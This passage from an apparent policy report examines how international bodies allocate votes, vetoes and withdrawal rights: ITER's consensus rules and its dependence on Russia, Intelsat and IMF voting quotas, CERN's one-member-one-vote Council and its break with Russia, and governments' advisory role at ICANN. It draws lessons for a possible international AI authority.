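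When formal negotiations to build the reactor began in November 2001, the participants were Canada, Euratom, Japan and Russia, according to the Commission's memorandum. The United States and China joined in February 2003 and South Korea that June. Canada left in December 2003 and India joined two years later. The United States had been absent for about four years, which did it little harm because it had not yet promised to build anything. It returned before the members had agreed on voting rules or chosen a site.

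The choice of site shows how the need for consensus can delay a decision and lead to concessions. By December 2003 the negotiators were deadlocked between Cadarache in France, which China and Russia supported, and Rokkasho in Japan, which the United States and South Korea supported. The deadlock lasted until June 2005, when Japan accepted Cadarache in return for a package of commitments. Euratom and Japan each promised €339 million for fusion research in Japan. Euratom also agreed to support a Japanese candidate for Director-General, to accept a larger share of Japanese staff, and to let Japanese companies supply some of the parts Euratom was due to provide, worth about a tenth of the construction cost.

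The dispute took 18 months to settle, largely through bargaining between Euratom and Japan. A majority vote would have been quicker, but the negotiators were split three against three, and the losing side could have withdrawn because it had not yet signed anything.

### Leaving is slow and expensive

The Agreement made another withdrawal like the American one much harder. No member could give notice during the first ten years, which ended in October 2017. Any member except Euratom can now leave at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. A country that gave notice in December 2026 would therefore remain a member until the end of 2027.

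A country that withdraws from ITER still owes its full contribution to the cost of construction, and if it leaves once the reactor is operating, it must also pay its share of dismantling it. Withdrawing during construction therefore saves little money on paper, and the country loses its vote. Euratom cannot withdraw, which protects the other members from being left with a half-built reactor on the territory of a member that has quit.

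Enforcement is weak, however. Members that disagree must first consult each other, and either side may then ask the Council's chair to mediate, which should take about three months. Arbitration follows only if both sides accept it. A government that left and refused to pay would face no compulsory court proceedings under the Agreement.

The Agreement also does not oblige a member to transfer material, equipment or technology contrary to its own export control laws. A government could therefore stop a sensitive delivery without withdrawing or, arguably, breaching the Agreement.

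### Paying in parts

ITER's members provide more than 80 per cent of the construction resources as *contributions in kind*, meaning components and staff instead of money. They divided the machine into about 90 packages and shared them out, and each member pays its own companies to make the parts it has promised. The Commission pointed out in 2006 that this would create a "high degree of interdependency" between the organisation and its members during construction.

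The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place, is an example. It consists of nine sectors that form a ring. South Korea made four and Europe five. The EU's fusion agency finished its last one in October 2026 with Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that ITER had installed six of the nine modules built around these sectors by the end of July. The ring cannot close without all nine, so a member that failed to deliver one would stop the others from using theirs.

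This arrangement is politically convenient, because governments spend most of their contribution at home. Valery Falkov, Russia's science minister, told the state news service Vesti in July 2026 that 90 per cent of his country's contribution came through Russian companies and research teams. Members also gain a good deal from staying, because they share the intellectual property on equal terms. A country that pays an eleventh of the construction cost can use what all seven learn.

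ITER's managers have limited control over their suppliers. They cannot transfer a faulty or late package to another country without the consent of the members concerned. After manufacturing problems, the Council agreed to study changes that would give the project more control over the quality of its supply chain, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

Members also owe cash, which pays for staff and assembly and is easier to withhold. ITER's financial report for 2021 records €531 million in cash contributions and €180 million in kind, so in a single year cash can far exceed its planned share of the total. The United States has the clearest record of missed payments. For the 2008 budget year, the Bush administration asked Congress for $160 million for ITER and received about $11 million. In the later 2010s, the United States again fell behind on its cash contributions while still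 making components. Science|Business reported that Bernard Bigot, then Director-General, said publicly that ITER's prospects depended on President Trump not scaling back American involvement.

The Agreement sets no penalty for paying late. In theory a member's weight in the Council reflects its contribution, but reducing a debtor's votes would require a unanimous decision, and so the debtor's own agreement. The United States therefore kept its seat, its vote and its vetoes throughout. Other members had good reason to be patient because they needed the American parts, including the central magnet that will start the current in the reactor.

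### Russia after 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine put the system under its greatest strain. The European Union, which hosts the reactor and pays the largest share, cut Russian state institutions off from many of its research programmes. But Russia kept its membership and its 9.1 per cent share of ITER, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*, which draws on a Euronews report.

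The first practical problem was the delayed shipment of a Russian-built magnet, a ring-shaped coil nine metres across and weighing 200 tonnes. It was due to leave St Petersburg in May 2022, but sanctions on Russian ships delayed it until 1 November, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by SpaceWar. The project was technically exempt from the sanctions, according to the title of Research Professional News' *France-based fusion project is technically exempt from sanctions over the war*, but the exemption did not by itself provide a ship that could dock in a European port. Pietro Barabaschi, who became Director-General in autumn 2022, admitted two years later that tension between Russia and the West had caused "some difficulties", according to another report on SpaceWar.

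Barabaschi's appointment is better evidence of cooperation than the shipment. In September 2022, seven months after the invasion, the Council chose him to succeed Bigot, who had died in office. Barabaschi is an Italian who had worked for the EU's fusion agency, and Russia, like any other member, could have vetoed him but did not.

Some members of the European Parliament wanted to exclude Russia from ITER. Teodorescu Måwe (2025), in *Russia's involvement in ITER*, a written question to the Commission, called Russian membership "deeply problematic" but acknowledged that excluding one party would endanger the whole project. Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, confirmed in July 2025 that the EU could not exclude Russia, according to the KSE Institute's *International thermonuclear experimental reactor*. A member can leave only by its own choice. The legal alternatives are to amend the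 Agreement, which all seven members must ratify, or to end it, which all seven must agree to.

ITER would also struggle to replace what Russia makes. Alain Bécoulet, a senior ITER official, told journalists in December 2026 that nobody else supplied the components Russia provides, which include gyrotrons (devices that heat the fuel with microwaves) and parts of the reactor's inner wall. If the remaining deliveries did not arrive, he said, "we will stop" (Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026), quoting the state agency TASS). He was speaking at a Russian government-backed congress in St Petersburg, where one would expect praise for Russia, but Teodorescu Måwe, who wanted to reduce Russia's role, described the dependence in much the same way.

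Critics see this dependence as a problem. European Pravda's *The unpeaceful atom* (2026), a Ukrainian opinion article, describes ITER as an alarming exception to sanctions for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Research Professional News' *Moscow “assures us of their full support”, says nuclear fusion project* reports that the EU's auditors suggested Russia's part in financing and building the reactor would lead to delays and higher costs, and that ITER disputed this. Both criticisms have some force, because a member that makes irreplaceable parts can also delay the project.

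Russia also keeps its vetoes over the project's relations with others. Britain, which used to take part through Euratom, has decided not to rejoin it. According to Science|Business, a separate arrangement to keep Britain partly involved in ITER would need the consent of the founding members, including Russia.

On the four tests of commitment, Russia joined, has stayed and has kept delivering parts. At its November 2025 meeting, which Russian representatives attended, the Council said that recent deliveries showed the support of all members, according to an ITER press release. Falkov led a delegation of 20 to the site in July 2026 (ITER, 2026). Yet by the standard of Downs and his co-authors, this is modest evidence for the voting rules, because the Council does not appear to have outvoted Russia on anything it cared about. The shared technology, the spending at home and the prestige of one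 of its last joint projects with the West would have been reason enough to stay, and the vetoes ensured that nobody could force it out.

Members will depend on one another less as the parts arrive, because a country that has delivered all its components can no longer stop construction by withholding them. They will pay for operation mostly in cash, but they will keep their vetoes. The Agreement lasts 35 years, until October 2042, with the last five reserved for shutting the reactor down. Under the schedule ITER's management presented in 2024, experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture needed for large amounts of fusion power, begin only in 2039. To allow time for them, the Council must agree unanimously by October 2036 to extend the Agreement, and it can add no more than ten years.

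## Voting shares that are revised as power shifts: Intelsat and the IMF

Intelsat and the IMF based votes on measurable quantities, whereas ITER's members fixed their voting weights when they drafted its rules and can change them only unanimously. Intelsat, a consortium of governments and telephone companies, ran the first global satellite network from 1964. From 1973, its members' shares changed every year with their use of the satellites. The IMF, which lends to countries that cannot meet their foreign payments, has a formula for its shares but applies it only when members holding 85 per cent of the votes agree.

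### An American majority at Intelsat

Intelsat's founding states began with temporary rules, printed in the UK Treaty Series as the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each signatory's quota set both its share of the costs and its share of the votes. The United States had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. According to Forethought, the quotas reflected international telephone traffic plus domestic calls over distances above 2,000 kilometres, which favoured a wide country like the United States. The American signatory, Comsat, was a private corporation set up under a 1962 law, and it also managed the system.

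Members were supposed to seek unanimity. If they failed, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary questions, so the United States could win alone and had all the voting power on the Banzhaf index. On fourteen listed matters, including satellite types, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5. With an American quota of 61, that meant 73.5 votes out of 100. The other members had only 39 between them, so none of these matters could pass without the United States, which needed at least 12.5 votes from others.

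The negotiators evidently chose the numbers with Europe in mind. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, and the European signatories had 30.5. The United States and its three non-European partners therefore fell four votes short of 73.5 and needed at least one European ally. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, however, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for choosing the satellites for the first global network and for the budgets, contracts and launches needed to build it. The four non-European members could then approve these decisions alone, so Europe could only delay them.

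To delay a proposal by blocking it under the first threshold, at least seven European states had to vote together, and Forethought notes that Britain had successfully pushed for European countries to be free to vote separately. Most decisions passed without a vote.

The agreement also protected the American majority as new members joined. Existing members' quotas would shrink in proportion, but all later members together could receive no more than 17 per cent, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 per cent. The agreement treated late payers more strictly than ITER does. They owed 6 per cent interest, lost their rights after three months, and could lose their membership if they still did not pay.

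### What the United States gave up

According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone but shared control because it wanted the public relations benefits of an international one. It also had a practical reason to share control, because a satellite call needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments controlled the stations and telephone networks on their own territory.

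The interim agreement committed its members to negotiate a permanent one, with a target date of January 1970. The interim rules would continue until a permanent agreement replaced them, which favoured the United States. The new treaty took effect only in February 1973. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), it needed acceptance by two-thirds of the interim members, holding two-thirds of the quotas. The United States held more than half the quotas, so it could have blocked the treaty and kept the old rules indefinitely.

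The United States accepted a much weaker position. The new rules linked votes to use of the system and, according to Forethought, capped the American share at 40 per cent however much it used. Important decisions on the new Board of Governors needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes or the support of all but three governors. With 40 per cent, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second. The treaty also created an assembly in which each state had one vote, and an international staff took over management from Comsat during the 1970s. The United States probably made these concessions partly because France and West Germany were already developing their own satellite, and it did not want its allies to build a competing network.

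Under the companion operating agreement, Intelsat recalculated each member's share annually from what that member had paid to use the satellites. Members whose shares rose paid in more capital, and those whose shares fell got some back. The American share had fallen to roughly a quarter by the 1980s. No one had to vote for these changes, and the United States received money in return for its lost votes. The measure was also hard to dispute or manipulate, because a member could raise its share only by buying more of the service.

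### The Soviet alternative

Intelsat was open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, including the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union never joined under the interim rules, which offered it little. It made few international calls, so a quota based on traffic would have been small, and it would have had to share the 17 per cent with every other late arrival. Blocking an important decision took more than 26.5 votes, so Moscow could not have blocked one even with the whole 17 per cent. It would also have helped to pay for a system that an American corporation managed.

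Soviet officials objected publicly to American domination, but the Soviet Union could also do without Intelsat. It launched its first Molniya communications satellite in April 1965. Molniya satellites followed long, tilted orbits that served the country's far north better than Intelsat's satellites above the equator could. These technical reasons make it hard to say how much the voting rules mattered in the Soviet decision to stay out.

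In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight other socialist states founded Intersputnik, a rival organisation in which each member had one vote. The contrast with Intelsat was good propaganda, and equal votes took little power from Moscow because the other members were its allies and depended on its satellites. The People's Republic of China joined Intelsat in 1977, replacing the government in Taiwan, and the Soviet Union joined in 1991. Intelsat's early rules, which some proposals for an AI authority copy, therefore held a Western alliance together without attracting its main rival.

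### How IMF quotas become votes

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the IMF's founding treaty in 1944 but did not join the IMF either. China was a founding member, and Beijing took over the seat from Taiwan in 1980. Russia joined in 1992.

Every IMF member has a quota. It determines what the member must pay in and most of its votes, and it guides how much the member can borrow. A member gets one vote for each 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, plus a number of *basic votes* that is the same for every member. Basic votes make up about 5.5 per cent of the total. With 191 members, each one's share in per cent is therefore approximately

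vote share = 0.945 × quota share + 0.03.

The United States has 17.4 per cent of IMF quotas and so about 16.5 per cent of the votes. The smallest members each have 0.03 per cent of the votes, nearly all of it from basic votes.

| Member | Share of IMF votes | Share of world output, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 26% |
| Japan | 6.1% | 4% |
| China | 6.1% | 17% |
| Germany | 5.3% | 4% |
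| France | 4.0% | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 4.0% | 3% |
| Italy | 3.0% | 2% |
| India | 2.6% | 4% |
| Russia | 2.6% | 2% |
| Brazil | 2.2% | 2% |

The output figures are rounded and use market exchange rates.

An ordinary IMF decision needs a simple majority of the votes cast, but the Executive Board, which runs the IMF day to day, usually decides by consensus. Changes to quotas need 85 per cent of the total voting power. Amending the treaty needs the same share and the approval of three-fifths of the members, according to a 2008 IMF summary of its reforms. Only the United States has enough votes to block such decisions alone. Members raised the threshold for amendments from 80 to 85 per cent in the 1970s, as the American share was falling below 20 per cent, so the United States kept its veto.

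Other members can block decisions by voting together. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original BRICS group, have just over 14 per cent of the votes, slightly too few to do so. With the five countries that joined them in 2024 and 2025 (Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia), they have almost 17 per cent, which is enough, though India would be unlikely to help increase China's influence.

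### China's slow rise

China had about 2.9 per cent of IMF votes until 2006. That year members agreed to special increases for China, South Korea, Mexico and Turkey, which the IMF (2008) called the most underrepresented members. The increase took China to 3.7 per cent, and a second round that took effect in 2011 added only about a tenth of a point. Members approved a larger reform in 2010 that raised China to 6.1 per cent, but the US Congress took five years to approve it, and it took effect in January 2016. China's voting share has not risen since. Its share of world output grew from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent over the same two decades.

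Since 2008 the IMF has used a quota formula that gives a weight of 50 per cent to economic output, 30 per cent to openness to trade and payments, 15 per cent to the variability of those flows and 5 per cent to currency reserves. The results are then compressed slightly to narrow the gaps between members. Applied in full, the formula would give China roughly twice its present quota share, but it only guides negotiations. The treaty requires a review at least every five years but does not require quotas to change.

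An IMF member's quota can change only with its consent. In a 2005 paper, IMF staff could therefore suggest offsetting increases in some quotas with "voluntary declines" in others, but the IMF could not order a cut. In practice, it raises some quotas faster than others, so the total grows and the remaining members' shares fall.

The American veto alone does not explain why China's share is so low. By the equation above, the United States needs about 15.8 per cent of the quotas to keep more than 15 per cent of the votes. If the IMF raised only China's quota, the American quota share would not fall from 17.4 to 15.8 per cent until total quotas had grown by almost 10 per cent. China's quota share could therefore reach nearly 15 per cent, more than double the present figure, without ending the American veto.

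Raising China's share is difficult because other underrepresented countries would also want increases, and every member left out would lose share. Japan would fall behind China, and the European members would lose votes. The Atlantic Council (2024) reported that the United States and Japan were reluctant to increase China's role substantially, which suggests they were concerned about China's influence as well as the veto.

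### The review that Congress has not approved

In December 2023, members agreed in the sixteenth general review to raise every quota by 50 per cent. This would leave all shares unchanged, so no government would lose votes. The increase still needs the consent of members holding 85 per cent of the quotas. That is impossible without the United States, where Congress has not approved it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in October 2026 that the administration was still seeking approval, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026), a report on the news site Newsroom America.

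A delay in the new quotas does the United States little harm, because the IMF can keep lending without them. According to the Bretton Woods Project (2024), a group critical of the IMF, the Fund arranged to borrow from individual governments in case consent to the quotas came late.

The seventeenth review, due by 2028, is the next chance to change the shares. In 2024 members promised to produce possible approaches to realignment by June 2025. The Bretton Woods Project (2025) reported that they then postponed this to spring 2026 and reduced it to general principles. Under the IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2026), issued in April, shares should "better reflect members' relative positions in the world economy", but no member's share should change excessively in any one review, and the poorest members should keep theirs. The first aim favours China, but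 the limit on change slows any increase in its share.

Members have also agreed to develop a new formula. According to the report on Bessent's statement, the United States supports a new formula and wants any realignment to reflect countries' relative position in the world economy. This position does not commit the United States to a larger Chinese share, because a new formula could give less weight to the measures on which China ranks high. The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reported in October that one option could raise Ethiopia's share, and that the G-24, a group of developing countries, wanted protection for small members.

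### China stayed and founded other lenders

China stayed in the IMF and pressed for a larger share. In 2024 its delegation called for full ratification of the sixteenth review, according to the Bretton Woods Project. China also lent to the IMF, beginning with a 2009 agreement to buy up to $50 billion of IMF notes. Chinese officials have held one of the deputy managing director posts since 2011, and the current deputy's proposed successor is also Chinese, according to China Daily's *Liao Min proposed to succeed Li Bo as IMF deputy managing director* (2026).

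At the same time, China founded lenders in which it had more influence. Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, while the IMF's 2010 reform was stuck in Congress, and the bank opened in January 2016. About 100 countries have joined, including Britain and the Netherlands but not the United States. China has about 26 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 75 per cent, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF. The New Development Bank, which the BRICS countries founded in 2014, gave its five founders equal votes.

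These banks finance development projects and do not replace the IMF's emergency lending. The closest substitute is a $100 billion currency reserve that the five BRICS countries agreed in 2014 to share, but a member can draw more than 30 per cent of its allowance only if it also has an IMF programme. China also kept paying into the older institutions. Mitchell (2026) found in *China in the Multilateral Development System* that China's contributions to the development bodies he covered had grown more than tenfold since 2010, to over $3 billion in 2024. Much of the recent increase went to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries.

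China has therefore remained a member and kept paying while its alternatives have grown, but this record is weaker evidence of compliance. The IMF reviews each member's economy, normally every year, but China's reviews stalled in 2007 and 2008 during a dispute over its exchange rate, and its vote share gave neither side a reason to give way. By the standard of Downs and his co-authors, staying was easy, because China did not need to borrow and the IMF could not make it change its policies.

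Russia has also stayed in the IMF since 2022, despite sanctions. Delegates walked out on a Russian official at a meeting of the IMF's steering committee in October 2026, according to *IMFC chair says global economy resilient; delegates walk out on Russian official* (Shalal, Lawder and Strupczewski, 2026).

### Who has to agree before votes move

After 1973, an Intelsat member that wanted to keep its old share had to persuade the others to change the rules. Getting a larger share at the IMF requires the other members' approval, and one of them can block the increase alone. The 1999 IAEA amendment has stalled for a similar reason, since it takes effect only once most members formally accept it.

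The IMF could adopt Intelsat's method by recalculating quotas from its formula every year, but the change would need 85 per cent of the votes. Based on recent data, the formula would probably give the United States less than 15 per cent, so Congress would have to approve a rule that ended the American veto. The best time to agree on automatic revision is when a body is new, before governments know who will gain from it.

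Intelsat's method was also tested under easier conditions. The organisation dealt with telephone traffic, and most of the votes the United States lost went to its allies or to developing countries. At the IMF, the largest gain would go to China. No case so far shows a leading power letting a formula transfer control to its main rival.

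## Equal votes among unequal payers: the CERN Council

CERN calculates each member's contribution from its national income and updates the figures regularly. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) gives every member state one vote in the Council that governs the laboratory, regardless of how much it pays. Intelsat also recalculated members' shares, based on their use of its satellites, but their votes changed along with their payments.

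The 25 members owe about 1.23 billion Swiss francs for 2026, according to CERN's published scale. Germany pays 20.4 per cent of this, Britain 15.1 per cent and France 13.0 per cent. The smallest payers are Serbia (0.32 per cent), Slovenia (0.27) and Estonia (0.17). Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia but has the same vote.

### What each decision needs

CERN (2023) lists the required majorities in the Council's Rules of Procedure. The last column applies them to the present membership.

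| Majority | Main uses | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| All members | Admitting a member; amending the Convention | 25 |
| Two-thirds of all members | New programmes; the scale of contributions; cooperation agreements; observer status; appointing or dismissing the Director-General; expelling a member that breaks its obligations | 17 |
| Two-thirds of members voting | The annual budget | 17 if all vote |
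| Simple majority of members voting | Everything else | 13 if all vote |

The 17 smallest contributors could approve a new programme even though they provide less than 23 per cent of the money. The nine smallest, which provide less than 6 per cent, could block one. An abstention makes the budget easier to pass. But where approval requires two-thirds of all members, an abstention works like a vote against, as it does under the absolute rules Vermeule examined.

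Members vote on admissions by secret ballot, so one state can keep an applicant out without the others knowing which state it was. The Council can also require consensus, as it does when admitting associate members, which pay a reduced contribution and have no vote.

The Convention gives large payers some protection against small ones. It divides CERN's work into programmes. A member must join at least one that belongs to the basic programme, but it can stay out of others and not pay for them. The Council can set a spending limit for a programme's initial period by a two-thirds majority, but any participating state can then veto a change to that limit. A member can also leave CERN at the end of the financial year after the one in which it gives notice. Yugoslavia, a founding member, and Spain both found the cost hard to bear. Yugoslavia left in 1961, and Spain left in 1969 and returned in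 1983.

A CERN member automatically loses its vote once its debt exceeds its contributions for the current and previous years, whereas a debtor at ITER keeps its vote. Two-thirds of all CERN members can restore the vote early if the state fell behind for reasons beyond its control and agrees to a repayment plan.

### Where payments count

Payments do affect votes in the Finance Committee, which represents every member state and advises the Council on money. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it votes, each state has one vote, but some proposals need what CERN calls a double majority, which also requires the support of states that provide a given share of contributions.

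The Council first adopted such a rule in 1991 and revised it in December 1994, according to CERN's *Resolutions of Council, Committee of Council, Finance Committee, Scientific Committee and ECFA*. At the same session it approved the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), now its main accelerator, and passed a resolution on Germany's contribution. The timing suggests that the largest payers wanted a safeguard before committing to an expensive machine. A CERN draft of the 1994 resolution states the aim more generally, as ensuring that financial decisions were "satisfactorily supported in terms of budgetary contributions", and sets the threshold at two-thirds of all contributions.

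The committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2022) set the present thresholds. The scale of contributions, the staff rules and the annual accounts need the support of states that provide 51 per cent of all contributions, as well as the usual majority of states. The budget, the medium-term plan and large separate projects need the support of states that provide both 70 per cent of the contributions of the members present, with abstentions counted as votes against, and 51 per cent of all contributions. Contract awards need only a simple majority of states.

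On the 2026 figures, no single state contributes enough to block the budget in the committee. If every member attends, Germany could block it with Britain, France or Italy. Germany and Italy have just enough, with 30.1 per cent between them. The 51 per cent rule is harder to use as a veto. Germany, Britain and France together provide 48.5 per cent, so the other 22 members could pass a proposal if they all supported it.

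A proposal that the committee rejects can still reach the Council. The Rules of Procedure require the Council to discuss it and send it back, either to CERN's management to amend or to the committee to reconsider. If the committee fails to recommend it a second time, the Council may vote on it anyway, and votes there are not weighted by payments. Large payers can therefore delay a proposal in the committee but cannot veto it there. The two stages were still in use in June 2026, when CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) needed support from states providing 51 per cent of contributions in the committee, but a simple majority of states in the Council.

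Large payers have influence beyond their single vote. CERN wants to build a larger accelerator, the Future Circular Collider, estimated to cost about €16 billion. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said it could not afford its expected share of €4 billion to €5 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*. Seventeen other members could lawfully approve the collider against Germany's vote, but they would struggle to pay for it if Germany stayed out of the programme. The Council plans to decide in 2028, according to *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028*, from Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics.

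### The break with Russia

Russia never had a vote at CERN. The Soviet Union signed its first cooperation agreement with CERN in 1967, and Russia later became an observer for the LHC. Observers can attend the Council's open sessions and parts of its restricted ones. Russia applied in 2012 for associate membership, which would have cost about €10 million a year, and withdrew the application in 2018, according to *Window to the West* (2024), an article in the Russian-language science publication T-invariant.

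On 8 March 2022, less than two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions. The resolution (CERN, 2022) needed votes from two-thirds of CERN's then 23 members, or 16 votes. All 23 had condemned the invasion at the UN General Assembly a week earlier.

Existing collaborations continued under a five-year agreement signed in 2019, which would renew automatically for another five years unless one side gave written notice at least six months before it expired. In June 2022 the Council declared that it intended to end the agreement but might reconsider (CERN, *Decision-Making in Respect of Renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement*, 2022). It made the final decision on 15 December 2023. CERN (2023) announced that cooperation would end on 30 November 2024, although Russian nationals employed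 by institutions elsewhere could stay.

CERN does not publish the votes. *Concerning CERN* (2024), a T-invariant article republished by the Russian exile news site Meduza, cites a Geneva Observer report that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. If that is right, at most 17 states voted to end the agreement, which required 16 votes. Two more abstentions would have defeated the motion, even with few or no votes against it.

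About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024), and about 90 were able to stay after the break by finding posts in Europe or the United States. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in Russian funding for running the experiments, about what Estonia pays as a member, and equipment worth 50 million francs promised by the Russian side. Russia's foreign ministry called CERN's decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads Russia's Kurchatov Institute and is close to Vladimir Putin, called the scientists' return a gift to Russia.

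### Why the Dubna agreement survived

The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, founded in 1956 at Dubna near Moscow, was once known as the "Soviet CERN". It is formally an international organisation with 16 members, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia, but Russia provides nearly 80 per cent of its budget and 93 per cent of its staff, according to Physics Today. In March 2022 the Council suspended the institute's observer status and barred new joint projects. The institute also had a cooperation agreement with CERN, due to expire on 27 January 2025, with the same renewal clause as Russia's agreement. A companion CERN resolution in June 2022 promised only to review the institute's agreement in good time, which took a simple majority.

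Opponents of the agreement needed a two-thirds vote by late July 2024, six months before it expired. T-invariant reported that they fell short in March and that Germany's abstention was decisive. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Sixteenth Session of the Council* (2024), the official summary of the March session, does not mention a vote. T-invariant's sources said that 13 of the 23 members voted to end the agreement at the June session, three fewer than the 16 required. If the March tally was similar, Germany's vote alone could not have changed the result, though its example may have influenced others. According to CERN, Germany then paid 21 per cent of contributions and Hungary 0.75 per cent, but an abstention or vote against had the same effect from either country.

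Many states abstained in June, and only Hungary clearly opposed ending the agreement, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*. László Lengyel, a Hungarian delegate, told Swiss journalists that Hungary simply wanted to continue a research collaboration that worked well. Other supporters of the agreement wanted to keep a channel open to Russian physicists. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's representative at CERN, argued that some of Dubna's research had military uses and that the link gave Russian spies access to new technology. Putin visited Dubna a week before the vote, and opponents of the agreement cited the visit as further evidence of the institute's ties to the Russian state.

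The official summary, CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024), records that the Council "decided not to terminate" the agreement. On the reported figures, more than half the members voted to terminate it, but it survived because the renewal clause made continuing the default. If the agreement had instead ended unless the Council renewed it, its supporters would have needed the same 16 votes that termination required. At most ten states had not voted for termination, so the agreement would have lapsed.

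How the Council counts abstentions mattered as much. Under the budget rule, which requires two-thirds of those voting, 13 votes to one or two would have ended the agreement. Because ending it required two-thirds of all members, governments could keep the link with Dubna by abstaining, without having to defend a recorded vote for it.

The same default had applied to Russia's own agreement, but there the opponents overcame it. The two results differed by about four votes. The Dubna agreement should now run until January 2030, so the next deadline for giving notice is mid-2029. In the meantime it covers little. According to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, a page for visiting researchers, the restrictions of March 2022 remain in place and only scientists who already worked with CERN can take part.

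### Allies inside, rivals outside

Twenty-one of CERN's 25 voting members are NATO allies, and the others are Austria, Israel, Serbia and Switzerland. Maggi and Morelli find that members with similar preferences can sustain majority rule more easily, and CERN's record fits this finding well. But that record is a poor guide to how equal votes would work among rivals, which is a problem for proposals to model an international AI laboratory on CERN (a "CERN for AI").

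Russia's case shows how a group of allies worked with a rival that had no vote. They cooperated for more than half a century, through much of the Cold War, under contracts that either side could decline to renew. Russia showed some commitment by paying for equipment and sending scientists, but because it never joined, it never had to accept defeat in a vote, which is the problem voting rules are meant to solve. The arrangement was also easy to end, unlike Russia's membership of ITER.

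Neither the United States nor China is a member or associate member of CERN. The United States is still an observer, but since 2020 its status has covered only the High-Luminosity LHC, a collider upgrade to which it contributes. China was not an observer in November 2024, when a presentation from CERN (2024) listed the active observers as Japan, the United States, the European Union and UNESCO (the UN's science and education agency). In March 2024, the director of China's Institute of High Energy Physics presented the country's own plans for a large collider to the Council.

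If the United States joined CERN as a full member, it would owe roughly half of all contributions under the current formula, based on current national incomes. If China joined instead, it would owe roughly two-fifths. Either would have one vote in 26. The Council could cap the payment by a two-thirds majority, but the large state would still be easy to outvote. American and Chinese physicists already work on CERN's experiments without membership, so neither government has much reason to accept those terms.

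## Advice that is hard to overrule: governments at ICANN

At ICANN, governments have no vote on the Board, whereas every member government has an equal vote at CERN. Governments advise ICANN's Board through the Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC). The Board can reject this advice, but it needs a larger majority than usual if no government in the committee objected to the advice.

ICANN's most sensitive task is coordinating the *root* of the domain name system, a list that computers consult to find each top-level domain, such as .com, .br or .ru. If a country's domain vanished from the list, most of the world would soon lose access to websites and email addresses that use it. Until 2016 the United States had final approval over changes to the root, which Russia, China and many other governments resented.

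### Sixteen directors, none from a government

*Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) gives ICANN 16 voting directors. A nominating committee chooses eight. The regional bodies that hand out numerical addresses, the managers of country domains, and the group responsible for generic domains such as .com choose two each. An organisation for ordinary users chooses one, and the last is ICANN's president. Apart from the president, no more than five directors may come from any one of the world's five regions. Companies that sell domain names belong to the generic domains group, which makes ICANN the only one of the five bodies in this report where companies help choose the people who vote. This is a precedent for anyone who wants AI companies to have a role in an international authority.

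Government officials cannot be directors. The GAC sends a liaison to the Board, who can speak at meetings but not vote, and a delegate to the nominating committee. The bylaws are inconsistent on whether the delegate can vote there. If the delegate can, governments would have only one of the committee's 18 votes.

### What 60 per cent means

Any national government can join the GAC, and the United States, Russia and China are all members. The committee seeks consensus, but a single formal objection prevents it. The chair then reports the full range of views to the Board, under the GAC's *Operating Principles* (2025).

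The Board must consider all GAC advice and give reasons if it does not follow it. It can reject consensus advice only by a vote of at least 60 per cent, and the Board and the GAC must then try in good faith to find a solution that both accept. If they fail, the Board can still act against the advice, but it must again give reasons.

The 60 per cent rule applies to the directors present, because the bylaws count absent directors only when a rule refers to "all Directors". A meeting needs at least nine of the 16 directors.

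| Directors present | Simple majority | 60 per cent | Two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 14 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 12 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 6 |

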